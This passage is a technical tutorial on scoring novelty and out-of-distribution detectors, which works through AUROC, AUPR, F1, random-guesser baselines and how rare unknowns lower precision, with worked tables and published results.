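# Judging novelty detectors when unknowns are rare: AUROC, AUPR, F1 and random baselines

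## What a novelty detector outputs and how it is scored

A novelty detector, also called an out-of-distribution detector, is a program that runs alongside a machine-learning model and estimates whether each new input resembles the model's training data. Developers add one because an ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of the classes it was trained on. For example, a network trained to sort handwritten digits into ten classes will also put a handwritten letter into one of the ten. Here, a known input is one from the training distribution, and an unknown input is one from outside it. Unknown is the positive class because the detector's purpose is to find unknowns. The prevalence, written π, is the share of unknowns among all inputs.

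A novelty detector gives each input a number, called its novelty score. Someone then has to decide how high a score must be to raise an alarm, and someone, often a different person, has to judge whether the scores are any good.

### One detector: the maximum softmax probability

The simplest detector in common use needs only the classifier itself. A neural classifier computes one raw number per class. The softmax function takes the exponential of each number and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive values that add up to 1 and look like probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the largest of these values, the maximum softmax probability, as a sign of familiarity. The negative of this value is a novelty score, so an input looks more novel when its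 maximum softmax probability is lower.

That probability can't be taken literally. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a digit classifier, the average top-class probability was 91%. A user who trusted everything above 90% would have accepted much of the noise. But real digits mostly got even higher values, so the order of the scores still helped separate digits from noise. The detector's AUROC on this task was 90%, where chance is 50%. AUROC, defined below, measures ordering, and most metrics in this field depend only on the order of the scores.

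### From scores to alarms

Here is a test set invented for illustration, with three unknown and seven known inputs sorted from most to least novel by their top-class probability. Each row shows the result of flagging that input and every input above it.

| Rank | Top-class probability | Truth | TPR (recall) | FPR | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | unknown | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
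| 2 | 0.48 | known | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.55 | unknown | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.63 | known | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.70 | known | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.78 | unknown | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 0.86 | known | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.91 | known | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 0.96 | known | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.99 | known | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

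Suppose the operator sets the threshold at 0.60, so that any top-class probability below it raises an alarm. The detector flags the first three inputs. Two of them are unknown and one is not, and one unknown further down the list escapes. Statisticians lay these outcomes out in a confusion table:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown input | 2 true positives (TP) | 1 false negative (FN) |
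| Known input | 1 false positive (FP) | 6 true negatives (TN) |

All the single-threshold metrics are ratios of these four counts.

- The true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is TP / (TP + FN), the share of unknown inputs that the detector flags. Here it is 2/3.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is FP / (FP + TN), the share of known inputs that it flags, here 1/7.
- Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged inputs that really are unknown, here 2/3.
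- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In counts it is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), here 4/6 or 0.67.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is closer to the smaller of the two. A detector therefore cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything, which gives perfect recall but poor precision. F1 does not use the true negatives. Of the four metrics, only the FPR does, and when unknowns are rare the true negatives are usually the biggest cell in the table.

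FPR95 is the false positive rate at the highest threshold where the detector catches at least 95% of the unknowns. With three unknowns, the detector must catch all three, which it does at rank 6, where the FPR is 0.43.

Published FPR95 figures need some care, because they often treat known inputs as the positive class instead of unknown ones. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) defines FPR95 this way. It sets the threshold so that 95% of known inputs pass, then measures the share of unknowns that also pass. On the list above, all seven known inputs would have to pass, so the detector could flag only the top-ranked item and would miss two of the three unknowns. The same scores would then give an FPR95 of 0.67 instead of 0.43. F1 also has a second meaning. For systems that sort inputs into the known classes plus one extra class for everything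 unknown, the survey uses F1 to mean an average over all the classes, which can be high even when the score for the unknown class is low.

### Two curves from one ranked list

Two testers may choose different thresholds, so the usual approach is to try every threshold and plot the results as a curve.

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots TPR on the vertical axis against FPR on the horizontal axis. It starts at the bottom left corner, where nothing is flagged, and follows the ranked list from the top. The example has three unknown inputs and seven known ones, so each unknown moves the curve up by 1/3 and each known moves it right by 1/7. The curve goes up one step, right one, up one, right two, up one, and then right four along the top edge.

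AUROC is the area under this staircase. Each step to the right adds a column that is 1/7 wide and as high as the TPR at that step. One column has height 1/3, two have height 2/3 and four have height 1, so the area is (1/3 + 4/3 + 4) / 7, or 0.81.

AUROC can also be calculated by comparing pairs, which is the better method to remember. Pairing each unknown input with each known input gives 21 pairs. The top-ranked unknown has the higher novelty score in all seven of its pairs, the next in six and the last in four, which makes 17 out of 21, or 0.81 again. AUROC is the chance that a randomly picked unknown scores higher than a randomly picked known input, with a tie counting as half. Statisticians used this quantity long before machine learning did. Davis and Goadrich (2006) point out in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* that it is equivalent to the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney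 statistic, which tests whether one group tends to rank above another.

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at the same ten thresholds, and is more jagged than the ROC curve. Precision starts at 1.00, falls to 0.50 when the first known input arrives, rises to 0.67 with the second unknown, drops to 0.40, recovers to 0.50 and then declines to 0.30. That last value is the prevalence of unknowns, because the detector has by then flagged every input. Davis and Goadrich proved that for a fixed test set the two curves contain the same confusion tables, except at zero recall, where precision doesn't determine the number of false alarms. Anyone who knows the numbers of known and unknown inputs can therefore convert one curve into the other, although the curves emphasize different errors.

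Average precision summarises the second curve. It is the sum of the precision values at the points where recall rises, each weighted by the size of the rise. Recall rises by 1/3 at ranks 1, 3 and 6, so average precision is (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.50) / 3, or 0.72.

People often call this number the AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, but software developers differ on whether the two are equivalent. In Python, scikit-learn's *average_precision_score* computes the sum just described, and its developers warn that joining the curve's points with straight lines gives a different area, which can be too optimistic. Lightning AI's developers use the same formula for *Average Precision* and call the result equivalent to the area under the curve. On the list of ten, the straight-line area is 0.68, which is lower than the sum.

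The warning matters most when the points are far apart. A straight line between two thresholds is valid on a ROC curve because an operator could reach any point on it by choosing between the thresholds with a weighted coin toss. The same coin toss does not produce a straight line in precision and recall. Davis and Goadrich give a case with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives in which one threshold yields 5 true positives and 5 false positives, and the next yields 10 and 30. Between the two, each extra true positive adds five false positives. At 7 true positives there are 15 false positives, so precision is 0.318, whereas a straight line would put it at 0.40. In an extreme example, with 433 positives among more than 56,000 inputs and a curve built from a single good point, straight lines gave an area of 0.50 and correct interpolation gave 0.031.

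A detector that gives nearly every input its own score leaves few such gaps, so average precision can safely replace the AUPR. But when a detector outputs only a handful of distinct scores, a published AUPR is hard to interpret without knowing how the software computed it.

### Which metrics contain the prevalence

TPR is computed only from unknown inputs and FPR only from known ones. Adding more known inputs of the same kind to the test set does not change the TPR, and it changes the FPR only through sampling noise, because the FPR's numerator and denominator grow in proportion. The ROC curve plots only these two rates, so AUROC does not depend on the prevalence of unknowns.

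Precision is different, because it divides one group by a mixture of both. Written with rates in place of counts,

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

The second term in the denominator represents false alarms. As unknowns get rarer, this term grows relative to the first, so precision falls even though the detector has not changed. F1, average precision and the AUPR are all computed from precision, so they fall too.

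*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) shows how class balance affects precision and F1, using two test sets of 20 items. In both, the classifier has a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4. With ten positives and ten negatives, precision and F1 are both 0.6. With five positives and fifteen negatives, precision drops to 0.33 and F1 to 0.43. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is 0.6 in both sets.

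The invented list shows the same effect on the areas under the curves. If each of the seven known inputs is replaced with ten identical copies, unknowns make up 3 of 73 inputs, about 4%. Unknowns still rank above known inputs in 81% of pairs, so AUROC stays at 0.81. Average precision falls from 0.72 to 0.42. At the 0.60 threshold, F1 falls from 0.67 to 0.27 because there are now ten false alarms instead of one.

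### How AUROC and AUPR became the standard pair

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed common tasks, common metrics and a baseline detector for the field. They ruled out accuracy as a metric because a model can score well by always guessing the negative class when that class is far more likely. In one of their tests, they trained a classifier on Reuters news stories from six subjects and used stories from two other subjects as unknowns. The unknowns made up about 4.5% of the test set, so a detector that never flagged anything would have been right about 95% of the time.

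Hendrycks and Gimpel chose AUROC because it doesn't require picking a threshold. They added the AUPR because, they wrote, AUROC is "not ideal" when the two classes have greatly differing base rates, and the AUPR "adjusts" for them. The base rate greatly influences the AUPR, as they note in the same paragraph, so "adjusts" is slightly misleading if read as removing the base rate's effect. Because of this influence, they reported the AUPR twice, once with unknown inputs as positive (AUPR-Out) and once with known inputs as positive (AUPR-In), each beside the value a random detector would get. AUROC needed only one column, because reversing both the labels and the sign of the scores leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged.

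Seven years later, Lang and colleagues still listed AUROC and AUPR as the threshold-free metrics in common use for text, with much the same justification, but they called AUROC "biased" under severe imbalance. That is too strong. AUROC estimates the chance of a correct pairwise ordering without bias whether unknowns make up 1% or 50% of the data, though the estimate is noisier when there are few unknowns. Its separate limitation is that it doesn't measure how many of the alarms are false.

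On the Reuters test, the maximum softmax probability scored an AUROC of 92%, an AUPR-In that rounds to 100%, and an AUPR-Out of 56%, compared with a random detector's AUPR-Out of 4.5%. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale, which they called debatable and imprecise, that rates any AUROC above 90% as excellent. But a metric can be useful for comparing detectors and still be almost useless for deciding whether to use one. An editor making that decision needs to know how many off-topic stories the detector would catch and how many false alarms it would raise each day, which can't be worked out without the prevalence of off-topic stories in the newsroom's own feed. A researcher with a rival method needs to know which detector is better, and both are tested on the same stories with the same share of unknowns.

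## What random guessing scores on each metric

The AUPR-Out of 56% on the Reuters test is hard to interpret without knowing that random guessing scores 4.5%. Random guessing always has an AUROC of 0.5. Its precision, F1 and AUPR depend on the prevalence, and its F1 also depends on how many inputs it flags.

### A detector that ignores its input

Suppose a detector flags a random share q of all inputs. On average, it flags unknown and known inputs at the same rate, so its TPR and FPR both equal q. As q goes from 0 to 1, the detector moves along the diagonal of the ROC plot, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen unknown input scores higher than a randomly chosen known one, and with random scores this happens half the time.

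Putting q in place of both rates in the formula for precision gives

precision = π × q / (π × q + (1 − π) × q) = π.

The q cancels. Whether the guesser flags ten inputs or ten thousand, the share of unknowns among them is on average the share of unknowns in the whole test set. F1 is the harmonic mean of this precision and a recall of q, so

F1 = 2πq / (π + q).

Here q does not cancel, so the F1 of a random detector depends on how often it raises an alarm.

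Because precision stays at π for every level of recall, the precision-recall curve of a guesser is a flat line at height π. Its AUPR-Out is therefore π and its AUPR-In is 1 − π. Hendrycks and Gimpel call this value approximate, and on a small test set the approximation is loose. Average precision uses the precision only at ranks where an unknown sits, and each unknown counts toward its own precision, which pushes the average up. Working from the definition, the expected average precision of a random ordering of M inputs is

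π + (1 − π) × (H − 1) / (M − 1), where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M.

With 500 unknowns among 10,000 inputs, the expected average precision of a random ordering is 0.051, close to the fraction of unknowns, π = 0.05. With 5 unknowns among 100 inputs it is 0.090, almost twice π, and individual random orderings vary widely around that value.

### Guessers at a prevalence of 5%

The table below scores four guessers on a test set of 1,000 inputs, 50 of them unknown. The class-prior guesser flags each input with probability equal to the prevalence, so it flags about 50. The coin flipper flags about 500. The other two use no randomness; one flags every input and the other flags none. The scores come from the formulas above and the definitions of the averages, which follow the table.

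| Guesser | Inputs flagged | Unknowns caught | F1 | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | Two-class macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-prior | 50 | 2.5 | 0.050 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.500 |
| Coin flip | 500 | 25 | 0.091 | 0.500 | 0.627 | 0.373 |
| Flag everything | 1,000 | 50 | 0.095 | 0.050 | 0.005 | 0.048 |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.950 | 0.926 | 0.487 |

For the class-prior guesser, q equals π, so the F1 formula reduces to π, here 0.05. The guesser's accuracy is 0.905, because it correctly flags 0.05 × 0.05 of all inputs as unknown and correctly passes 0.95 × 0.95 of them as known.

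Some software computes F1 for each class and then averages the scores. With known inputs as the positive class, the class-prior guesser has a precision and recall of 0.95, so its F1 is also 0.95. Weighted F1 multiplies each class's F1 by that class's share of the test set and adds the results, which gives 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.905 again. Macro F1 is the unweighted mean of the two scores, which is 0.5 for this guesser at any prevalence.

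A developer could therefore truthfully report an F1 of 0.05, 0.5 or 0.905 for the same guesses. When unknowns are rare, weighted F1 is almost entirely a score for recognising known inputs, and the guesser that never raises an alarm gets 0.926 on it. An F1 near 0.9 on such a test set means little unless the developer says which average it is. (Macro F1 behaves differently again when the average runs over many known classes.)

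### The best guesser for each metric

A different guesser scores best in nearly every column of the table. In *The Dutch Draw*, van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022) object that researchers pick their dummy classifiers arbitrarily, and that beating an easy one may show nothing. For each metric, their method calculates the average score of every guesser in a family and uses the best average as the baseline.

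Each guesser in the family has one setting, the share θ of inputs it flags. Given M inputs, it rounds M × θ to a whole number and flags that many inputs, chosen at random without replacement. If the test set contains P unknowns, the number of true positives follows a hypergeometric distribution with mean θ × P. The other three cells of the confusion table follow from the true positives by subtraction, so the table contains only one independent random quantity.

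F1 is twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of P and the number of flagged inputs. The guesser flags a fixed number of inputs, so only the numerator is random, and the expected F1 is exactly 2θP / (P + Mθ). This is the earlier formula with θ in place of q. The formula is only an approximation for a guesser that tosses a separate coin for each input, because the number of flagged inputs also varies.

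The expression increases with θ up to θ = 1, so the best guesser for F1 flags everything and scores 2P / (P + M), or 2π / (1 + π). The table gives some of the other results in terms of the prevalence. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the TPR and the true negative rate (1 − FPR). The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between flags and true labels.

| Metric | Best guesser | Its expected score | At π = 0.05 |
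|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Flag everything | 1 | 1 |
| Precision | Any that flags something | π | 0.05 |
| F1 | Flag everything | 2π / (1 + π) | 0.095 |
| Accuracy | Always choose the larger class | the larger of π and 1 − π | 0.95 |
| Balanced accuracy | Any | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Matthews correlation | Any that flags some inputs but not all | 0 | 0 |

Most metrics have a best guesser this simple. One exception is the geometric mean of the TPR and the true negative rate. On a test set of ten examples, nine of them positive, the best guesser flags three.

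The F1 baseline rises with the share of positives. It is 0.209 on a data set of bank customers with 11.7% positives and 0.629 on a data set of heart patients with 45.9% positives. (The running text of the 2022 version gives 0.629 for the bank data, but its table and the formula both give 0.209.) On a test set that is half unknown, flagging everything scores 0.667, so a detector with an F1 of 0.65 there does worse than flagging everything.

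### Why no other guesser does better

The family contains only guessers that flag a fixed number of inputs at random. Other guessers are possible, such as one that flags every seventh input or one that tosses a coin whose bias changes halfway through. Pries, van de Bijl and colleagues (2023) proved in *The optimal input-independent baseline for binary classification* that none of these has a better expected score than the best member of the family.

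The proof requires that the metric not depend on the order of the inputs and that the test set be in random order. The first condition holds for any metric computed from the four cells of the confusion table. Without the second, the highest score would go to whichever fixed pattern of flags happened to match the labels, which Pries and colleagues regard as luck.

A guesser that ignores its inputs amounts to a set of probabilities over all possible patterns of flags, and its expected score is the average over those patterns, weighted by their probabilities. Two patterns with the same number of flags are rearrangements of each other, so they have the same expected score over all orderings of the test set, and only the number of flags matters. M inputs can receive anywhere from 0 to M flags, which gives M + 1 possible expected scores. The guesser's expected score is a weighted average of these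 values, so it can't exceed the largest of them, which is the Dutch Draw baseline.

Some metrics can be undefined for certain patterns of flags, as precision is when nothing is flagged. Pries and colleagues assign the worst possible value to such cases so that a guesser cannot gain from them. The theorem applies to detectors that output flags, so it does not directly cover AUROC or average precision, which need a ranking. For those metrics, the random ordering described earlier serves as the reference.

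### Which guesser is the fair reference

Van de Bijl and colleagues consider their baseline a minimum requirement for any new classifier and a score below it a major warning sign. They trained five standard algorithms on the heart data with default settings. Two, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, scored below the baseline on F-beta, a family of metrics that includes F1. Neither had been tuned for that metric, but van de Bijl and colleagues call the comparison fair because the baseline is such a low standard.

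That conclusion is too strong for F1. The test set held a tenth of 303 patients, about 30 people, so luck could account for some of the shortfall. A larger test set would not fix a second problem. Suppose a cautious detector receives 10,000 inputs, 500 of them unknown, and raises 35 alarms, 25 of them correct. Its F1 is 50/535, or 0.093, while flagging everything scores 0.095. The detector fails the Dutch Draw standard, even though 71% of its alarms are correct and flagging everything raises 9,500 false alarms. It has learned a good deal about novelty, but its threshold is badly placed for F1.

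A better baseline for testing whether a detector has learned anything is a random guesser that flags the same number of inputs. A guesser that flags 35 inputs would catch 1.75 unknowns on average and have an F1 of 0.0065. The cautious detector's F1 is 14 times as high. The two F1 scores have the same denominator, so their ratio equals the ratio of the precisions, 0.714 to 0.05. Cohen's kappa, a widely used measure of agreement, includes this kind of baseline by correcting accuracy for the agreement expected from a guesser that flags as many inputs as the detector does.

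The class-prior guesser is the matched random baseline only when the detector raises about as many alarms as there are unknowns. It is too weak as a general baseline for F1. At a prevalence of 5%, a detector with an F1 of 0.08 scores higher than the class-prior guesser but lower than a coin flip. As unknowns get rarer, the F1 of flagging everything approaches twice that of the class-prior guesser.

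The right baseline therefore depends on the claim. A developer who claims a high F1 should at least beat 2π / (1 + π), which anyone can get without a detector by flagging every input. A claim about accuracy should be compared with the accuracy of never flagging anything. A score below either baseline reflects both the detector and its threshold, so the same detector may beat the baseline at a different threshold.

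### Lift and chance correction

Once a reader has the baseline, there are two common ways to express how far a detector is above it:

lift = score / base

chance-corrected score = (score − base) / (1 − base)

Lift measures how many times better than guessing the detector is. The chance-corrected score is 0 for guessing, 1 for a perfect detector, and negative for a detector that does worse than guessing. For AUROC, where the base is always 0.5, the chance-corrected score equals 2 × AUROC − 1. Van de Bijl and colleagues suggest the same correction for scores above their baseline, with the best guesser's score as the base.

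Neither lift nor chance correction removes the effect of prevalence from precision or the AUPR. At a prevalence of 50%, a detector with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1 has a precision of 0.89, a lift of 1.8 and a chance-corrected precision of 0.78. At 5%, the same detector has a precision of 0.30, a lift of 5.9 and a chance-corrected precision of 0.26. Its lift has roughly tripled, while its chance-corrected precision has fallen to about a third. Lift rises partly because its maximum is 1 / prevalence, which is 2 at 50% and 20 at 5%.

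This causes trouble in the related task of detecting a classifier's own mistakes. The positive class is then the misclassified inputs, so the base rate is the classifier's error rate, and a more accurate classifier has a lower base rate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) compared single neural networks with the averaged predictions of an ensemble of 100 networks. The single networks had an average error rate of 8.0% and an AUPR of 48.2% for detecting errors, while the ensemble had an error rate of 6.2% and an AUPR of 43.9%. Judged by AUPR, the ensemble looks worse at detecting its own mistakes.

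Malinin and colleagues warn that a higher AUPR can simply mean that the classifier makes more errors. They prefer the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how fast the remaining error rate falls as a human corrects more of the predictions, starting with the most uncertain. A random order scores 0 and a perfect order scores 1, or 100%. The ensemble scores higher on this measure, with 86.8% against 84.6%.

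The lift, calculated from their AUPR figures, is 7.1 for the ensemble and 6.0 for the single networks, which puts the ensemble ahead, as the rejection ratio does. The chance-corrected AUPR puts the single networks ahead, at 0.44 against 0.40 for the ensemble. Correcting for chance is worthwhile when two methods are tested on the same data, although it cannot change their order because both have the same base rate. The correction is least reliable for comparing results from test sets with different base rates, which is where people most want to use it.

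### The 2016 results beside their baselines

Hendrycks and Gimpel's tables are good for practice because they include base values. The networks are a decade old, so the figures do not show what detectors can do now. In the table below, AUROC, AUPR and base are percentages from their paper. The lift and the two chance-corrected columns are calculated from those rounded figures.

| Test | Positive class | AUROC | Corrected AUROC | AUPR | Base | Lift | Corrected AUPR |
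|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSJ/Weblog | known words | 61 | 0.22 | 88 | 86 | 1.02 | 0.14 |
| WSJ/Weblog | unknown words | 61 | 0.22 | 30 | 14 | 2.1 | 0.19 |
| WSJ/Twitter | unknown words | 80 | 0.60 | 41 | 7.7 | 5.3 | 0.36 |
| Reuters6/Reuters2 | unknown stories | 92 | 0.84 | 56 | 4.5 | 12 | 0.54 |
| MNIST/All | unknown images | 91 | 0.82 | 98 | 80 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| MNIST errors | misclassified digits | 97 | 0.94 | 48 | 1.7 | 28 | 0.47 |
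| CIFAR-100 errors | misclassified photos | 87 | 0.74 | 62 | 21 | 3.0 | 0.52 |

In the WSJ tests, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to label the part of speech of each word in *Wall Street Journal* articles, then gave it words from weblogs or tweets as unknowns. On the weblog test, the AUPR-In is 88%, two points above guessing. Both numbers are rounded, so the true gap could be from one to three points. The AUPR-Out is only 30%, but that is about twice what guessing would score. The AUROC of 61% indicates that the detector separates weblog words from *Wall Street Journal* words only slightly better than guessing.

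Hendrycks and Gimpel marked the weblog test as unusually close to the training data. Weblogs are closer in style to newspaper prose than tweets are, and the network scores one word at a time. Many of the "unknown" words must be ordinary English used in an ordinary way, so a low score here partly results from labelling words by their source.

The Reuters AUPR-Out of 56% is 12 times what random guessing would score (4.5%), a lift of 12, although it is well below the AUROC of 92%. In the MNIST/All test, where the known inputs are handwritten digits and the unknowns combine letters, photographs and noise, the AUPR-Out is 98%. But unknowns make up 80% of that test set, so even a perfect detector would have a lift of only 1.25.

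In the two error-detection rows, the choice of metric changes which dataset the detector appears to handle better. The classifier was wrong on 1.7% of the handwritten digits in MNIST and 21% of the small photographs in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The detector did better on the digits by AUROC and lift, but better on the photographs by AUPR, with or without chance correction. AUROC is the better guide to how well the scores separate mistakes from correct answers, because it doesn't depend on the error rate. AUPR is more useful for predicting what a person checking the flagged predictions would find. They would generally find a larger share of real mistakes among the photographs, largely because the classifier made more mistakes there.

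### What a detector proves by beating the baseline

If a detector outscores a guesser with the same number of alarms, or a random ordering in the case of AUROC and AUPR, by more than luck would explain, its scores carry some information about which inputs are unknown. That is hard to establish when unknowns are few. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested all their AUROCs against chance with the Wilcoxon rank-sum test and found highly significant differences throughout, including for the 61% on weblogs. But significance only rules out pure guessing, and with thousands of words in a test set, even a very small advantage can be significant.

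The margin over the baseline also doesn't show how hard it was to achieve. Van de Bijl and colleagues say of their own method that if guessing scores 0.5 and a model scores 0.9, the gain might have required a deep understanding of the problem or just one easily available clue. In novelty detection, that clue could be the brightness of an image or the length of a text. A detector that used only brightness would beat random guessing on a test where the unknown images were darker, but would fail on unknown images of normal brightness. Comparing the detector with a simple baseline that scores inputs by brightness alone can reveal this weakness, which a comparison with random guessing cannot.

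A detector that does well on one kind of unknown can also do much worse on another. For the digit classifier, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 99% on images of uniform random noise and 85% on typeface letters. For the part-of-speech network, it had an AUROC of 80% on tweets and 61% on weblogs. All four results beat random guessing, but an operator who had seen only the noise result would have expected far too much from the detector on letters.

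## How a high AUROC can accompany mostly false alarms

A detector can have an AUROC far above chance on the kind of inputs it will meet in use and still raise mostly false alarms. AUROC compares one unknown input with one known input at a time, but in use, known inputs may outnumber unknowns by a hundred to one. Even a small FPR can then produce more false alarms than there are unknowns.

### Precision from Bayes' rule

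An operator who sees an alarm wants to know how likely it is that the input is unknown. The TPR and FPR run the other way, from the kind of input to the chance of an alarm. Bayes' rule converts between the two directions:

P(unknown | alarm) = P(alarm | unknown) × P(unknown) / P(alarm).

P(unknown) is the prevalence π, so the numerator is π × TPR. An alarm can come from either kind of input, which makes its total probability π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR. The quotient is the formula for precision used earlier:

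precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

Dividing the correct alarms by the false ones gives a version that is easier to use without a calculator:

correct alarms / false alarms = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR.

The detector affects only the second ratio, TPR to FPR. At a prevalence of 1%, the first ratio is 1/99, so the TPR has to be 99 times the FPR before half of the alarms are correct. A detector that already catches half of the unknowns can at most double its TPR, so any larger increase in the second ratio requires a lower FPR. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), which compares detectors of AI-generated images, one detector has a precision of 0.57 at a prevalence of 1%, while an ensemble with an FPR 9.4 times as high has a precision of 0.13.

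F1 depends on the same three quantities. Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, derives a general formula that for F1 becomes

F1 = 2 × TPR / (1 + TPR + FPR × (1 − π) / π).

### A detector with an AUROC of 0.95

Suppose a detector's novelty scores follow two normal curves of equal width, with the curve for unknown inputs centred d standard deviations above the one for known inputs. If we pick one input of each kind at random, the unknown input's score minus the known input's score follows a normal curve with mean d and standard deviation √2, measured in the same units as d. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, which is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. An AUROC of 0.95, which is excellent on the rough scale that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed, requires d = 2.33.

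The detector now receives 10,000 inputs, 100 of them unknown. The operator sets the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the centre of the known inputs, so that it flags 1% of them. This is also the centre of the unknown curve, so the detector catches half of the unknowns. It raises 50 correct alarms and 99 false ones. The table adds two other thresholds for the same detector, with counts rounded to whole inputs.

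| FPR | Unknowns caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36% | 36 | 36 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 1% | 50 | 99 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 75 | 495 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

An operator who wants at least half of the alarms to be correct has to let 64 of the 100 unknowns through.

An AUROC of 0.95 means that, on average, 5% of known inputs score higher than an unknown one. With 9,900 known inputs and 100 unknowns, an unknown has an average of 495 known inputs ranked above it, and any threshold low enough to flag the unknown also flags them as false alarms. The number varies widely between unknowns. The median unknown has about 99 known inputs above it, while the lowest-ranked ones have thousands.

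The detector's AUPR is about 0.40, against a random baseline of 0.01, so it ranks far better than chance but still puts many false alarms near the top. Rarity does not itself cap the AUPR, since a perfect ranking has an average precision of 1 at any prevalence, as *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, points out. However, each ranking error lowers the AUPR more when unknowns are rare.

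### The same threshold at other prevalences

If the operator keeps the 1% FPR threshold and only the prevalence changes, 10,000 inputs give these results:

| Prevalence | Unknowns | Unknowns caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 2,500 | 50 | 0.98 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 99 | 0.34 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 5 | 100 | 0.05 |

The AUROC is 0.95 in every row. The last two rows have nearly the same number of false alarms, but precision falls because there are fewer unknowns to catch. An operator at a prevalence of 0.1% therefore checks about as many false alarms as one at 1% but finds a tenth as many unknowns.

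Guéneau, Celisse and Delange (2026) proved in *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* that, for any fixed classifier and threshold, the expected share of alarms that are false in a large test set never falls as positives get rarer. So if an operator caps that share, the best achievable recall cannot rise as positives get rarer. With a cap of one half, the invented detector can catch 36% of unknowns at a prevalence of 1% and about 7% at 0.1%.

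A weak detector can produce an unusable number of false alarms even when unknowns aren't rare. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026) tested detectors of unusual events in surveillance video. When a detector learned and was scored on the same scene, the average AUROC was 0.704. At the threshold that caught 90% of anomalous frames, the median was 26,406 false alarms per hour. Rashidi assumed ten frames per second, or 36,000 per hour, so the FPR was about 73%. An FPR that high would overwhelm a reviewer at any prevalence, so the figure reflects the weakness of these detectors, although Rashidi presents it as what an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.9 means on an imbalanced stream.

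### What happens to measured precision

Developers often measure precision on a test set with many positives and expect roughly the same precision in use. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) presents data showing how far off this expectation can be. The paper's detector looked for sudden price moves in US stock-index futures to find the times of official economic announcements. Official records served as the ground truth.

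The evaluation used three pools of candidate dates. Every date in the first pool was a real central-bank announcement, so no detection could be false. The second pool held the first Friday of each month, when employment figures usually come out. In that pool, 82% of the candidates were real, and 9% of the detections were false. The third pool held business days 6 to 16 of each month, a range that included the inflation announcements. Only 10.5% of its candidates were real, and 487 of the 596 detections (82%) were false.

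Precision on the third pool was 0.183, close to the 0.177 that the Bayes formula gave and far below the 0.955 predicted by averaging the precision of the first two pools. The detector had a very high FPR, about 36%, but the first pool could not reveal this because it contained no negatives. The formula still needs rates that fit the pool it is applied to. Huang and colleagues used each pool's own TPR. By their counts, the detector caught 90% of the real announcements in the first pool but only 66% in the third.

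The same problem arises in monitoring AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a precision of 0.97 to 0.99 for flagging failed runs, on a test set where 144 of 165 runs had failed. The paper acknowledges that no real deployment fails that often and that most flags would be false at realistic failure rates. By the formula, a precision of 0.97 would fall to about 0.20 if 5% of runs failed.

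*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector of hijacked agents with an AUROC of 0.879. With attacks at 2% of runs and a threshold meant to catch 80% of them, its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If attacks were 0.1% of runs, its precision would be 0.004.

### Saito and Rehmsmeier's case against ROC plots

Saito and Rehmsmeier argued in 2015 that the ROC plot makes this easy to miss. They simulated five classifiers by drawing the scores of positives and negatives from separate distributions. In the table, N(3, 1) is a normal curve with mean 3 and variance 1. The Beta distributions run from 0 to 1: Beta(1, 1) is flat, Beta(4, 1) is concentrated near 1, and Beta(1, 4) is concentrated near 0. "Early retrieval" means how well a classifier does at the top of its ranked list. The AUROC for the "excellent" classifier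 is calculated from its distributions.

| Classifier | Scores of positives | Scores of negatives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | N(0, 1) | N(0, 1) | 0.5 |
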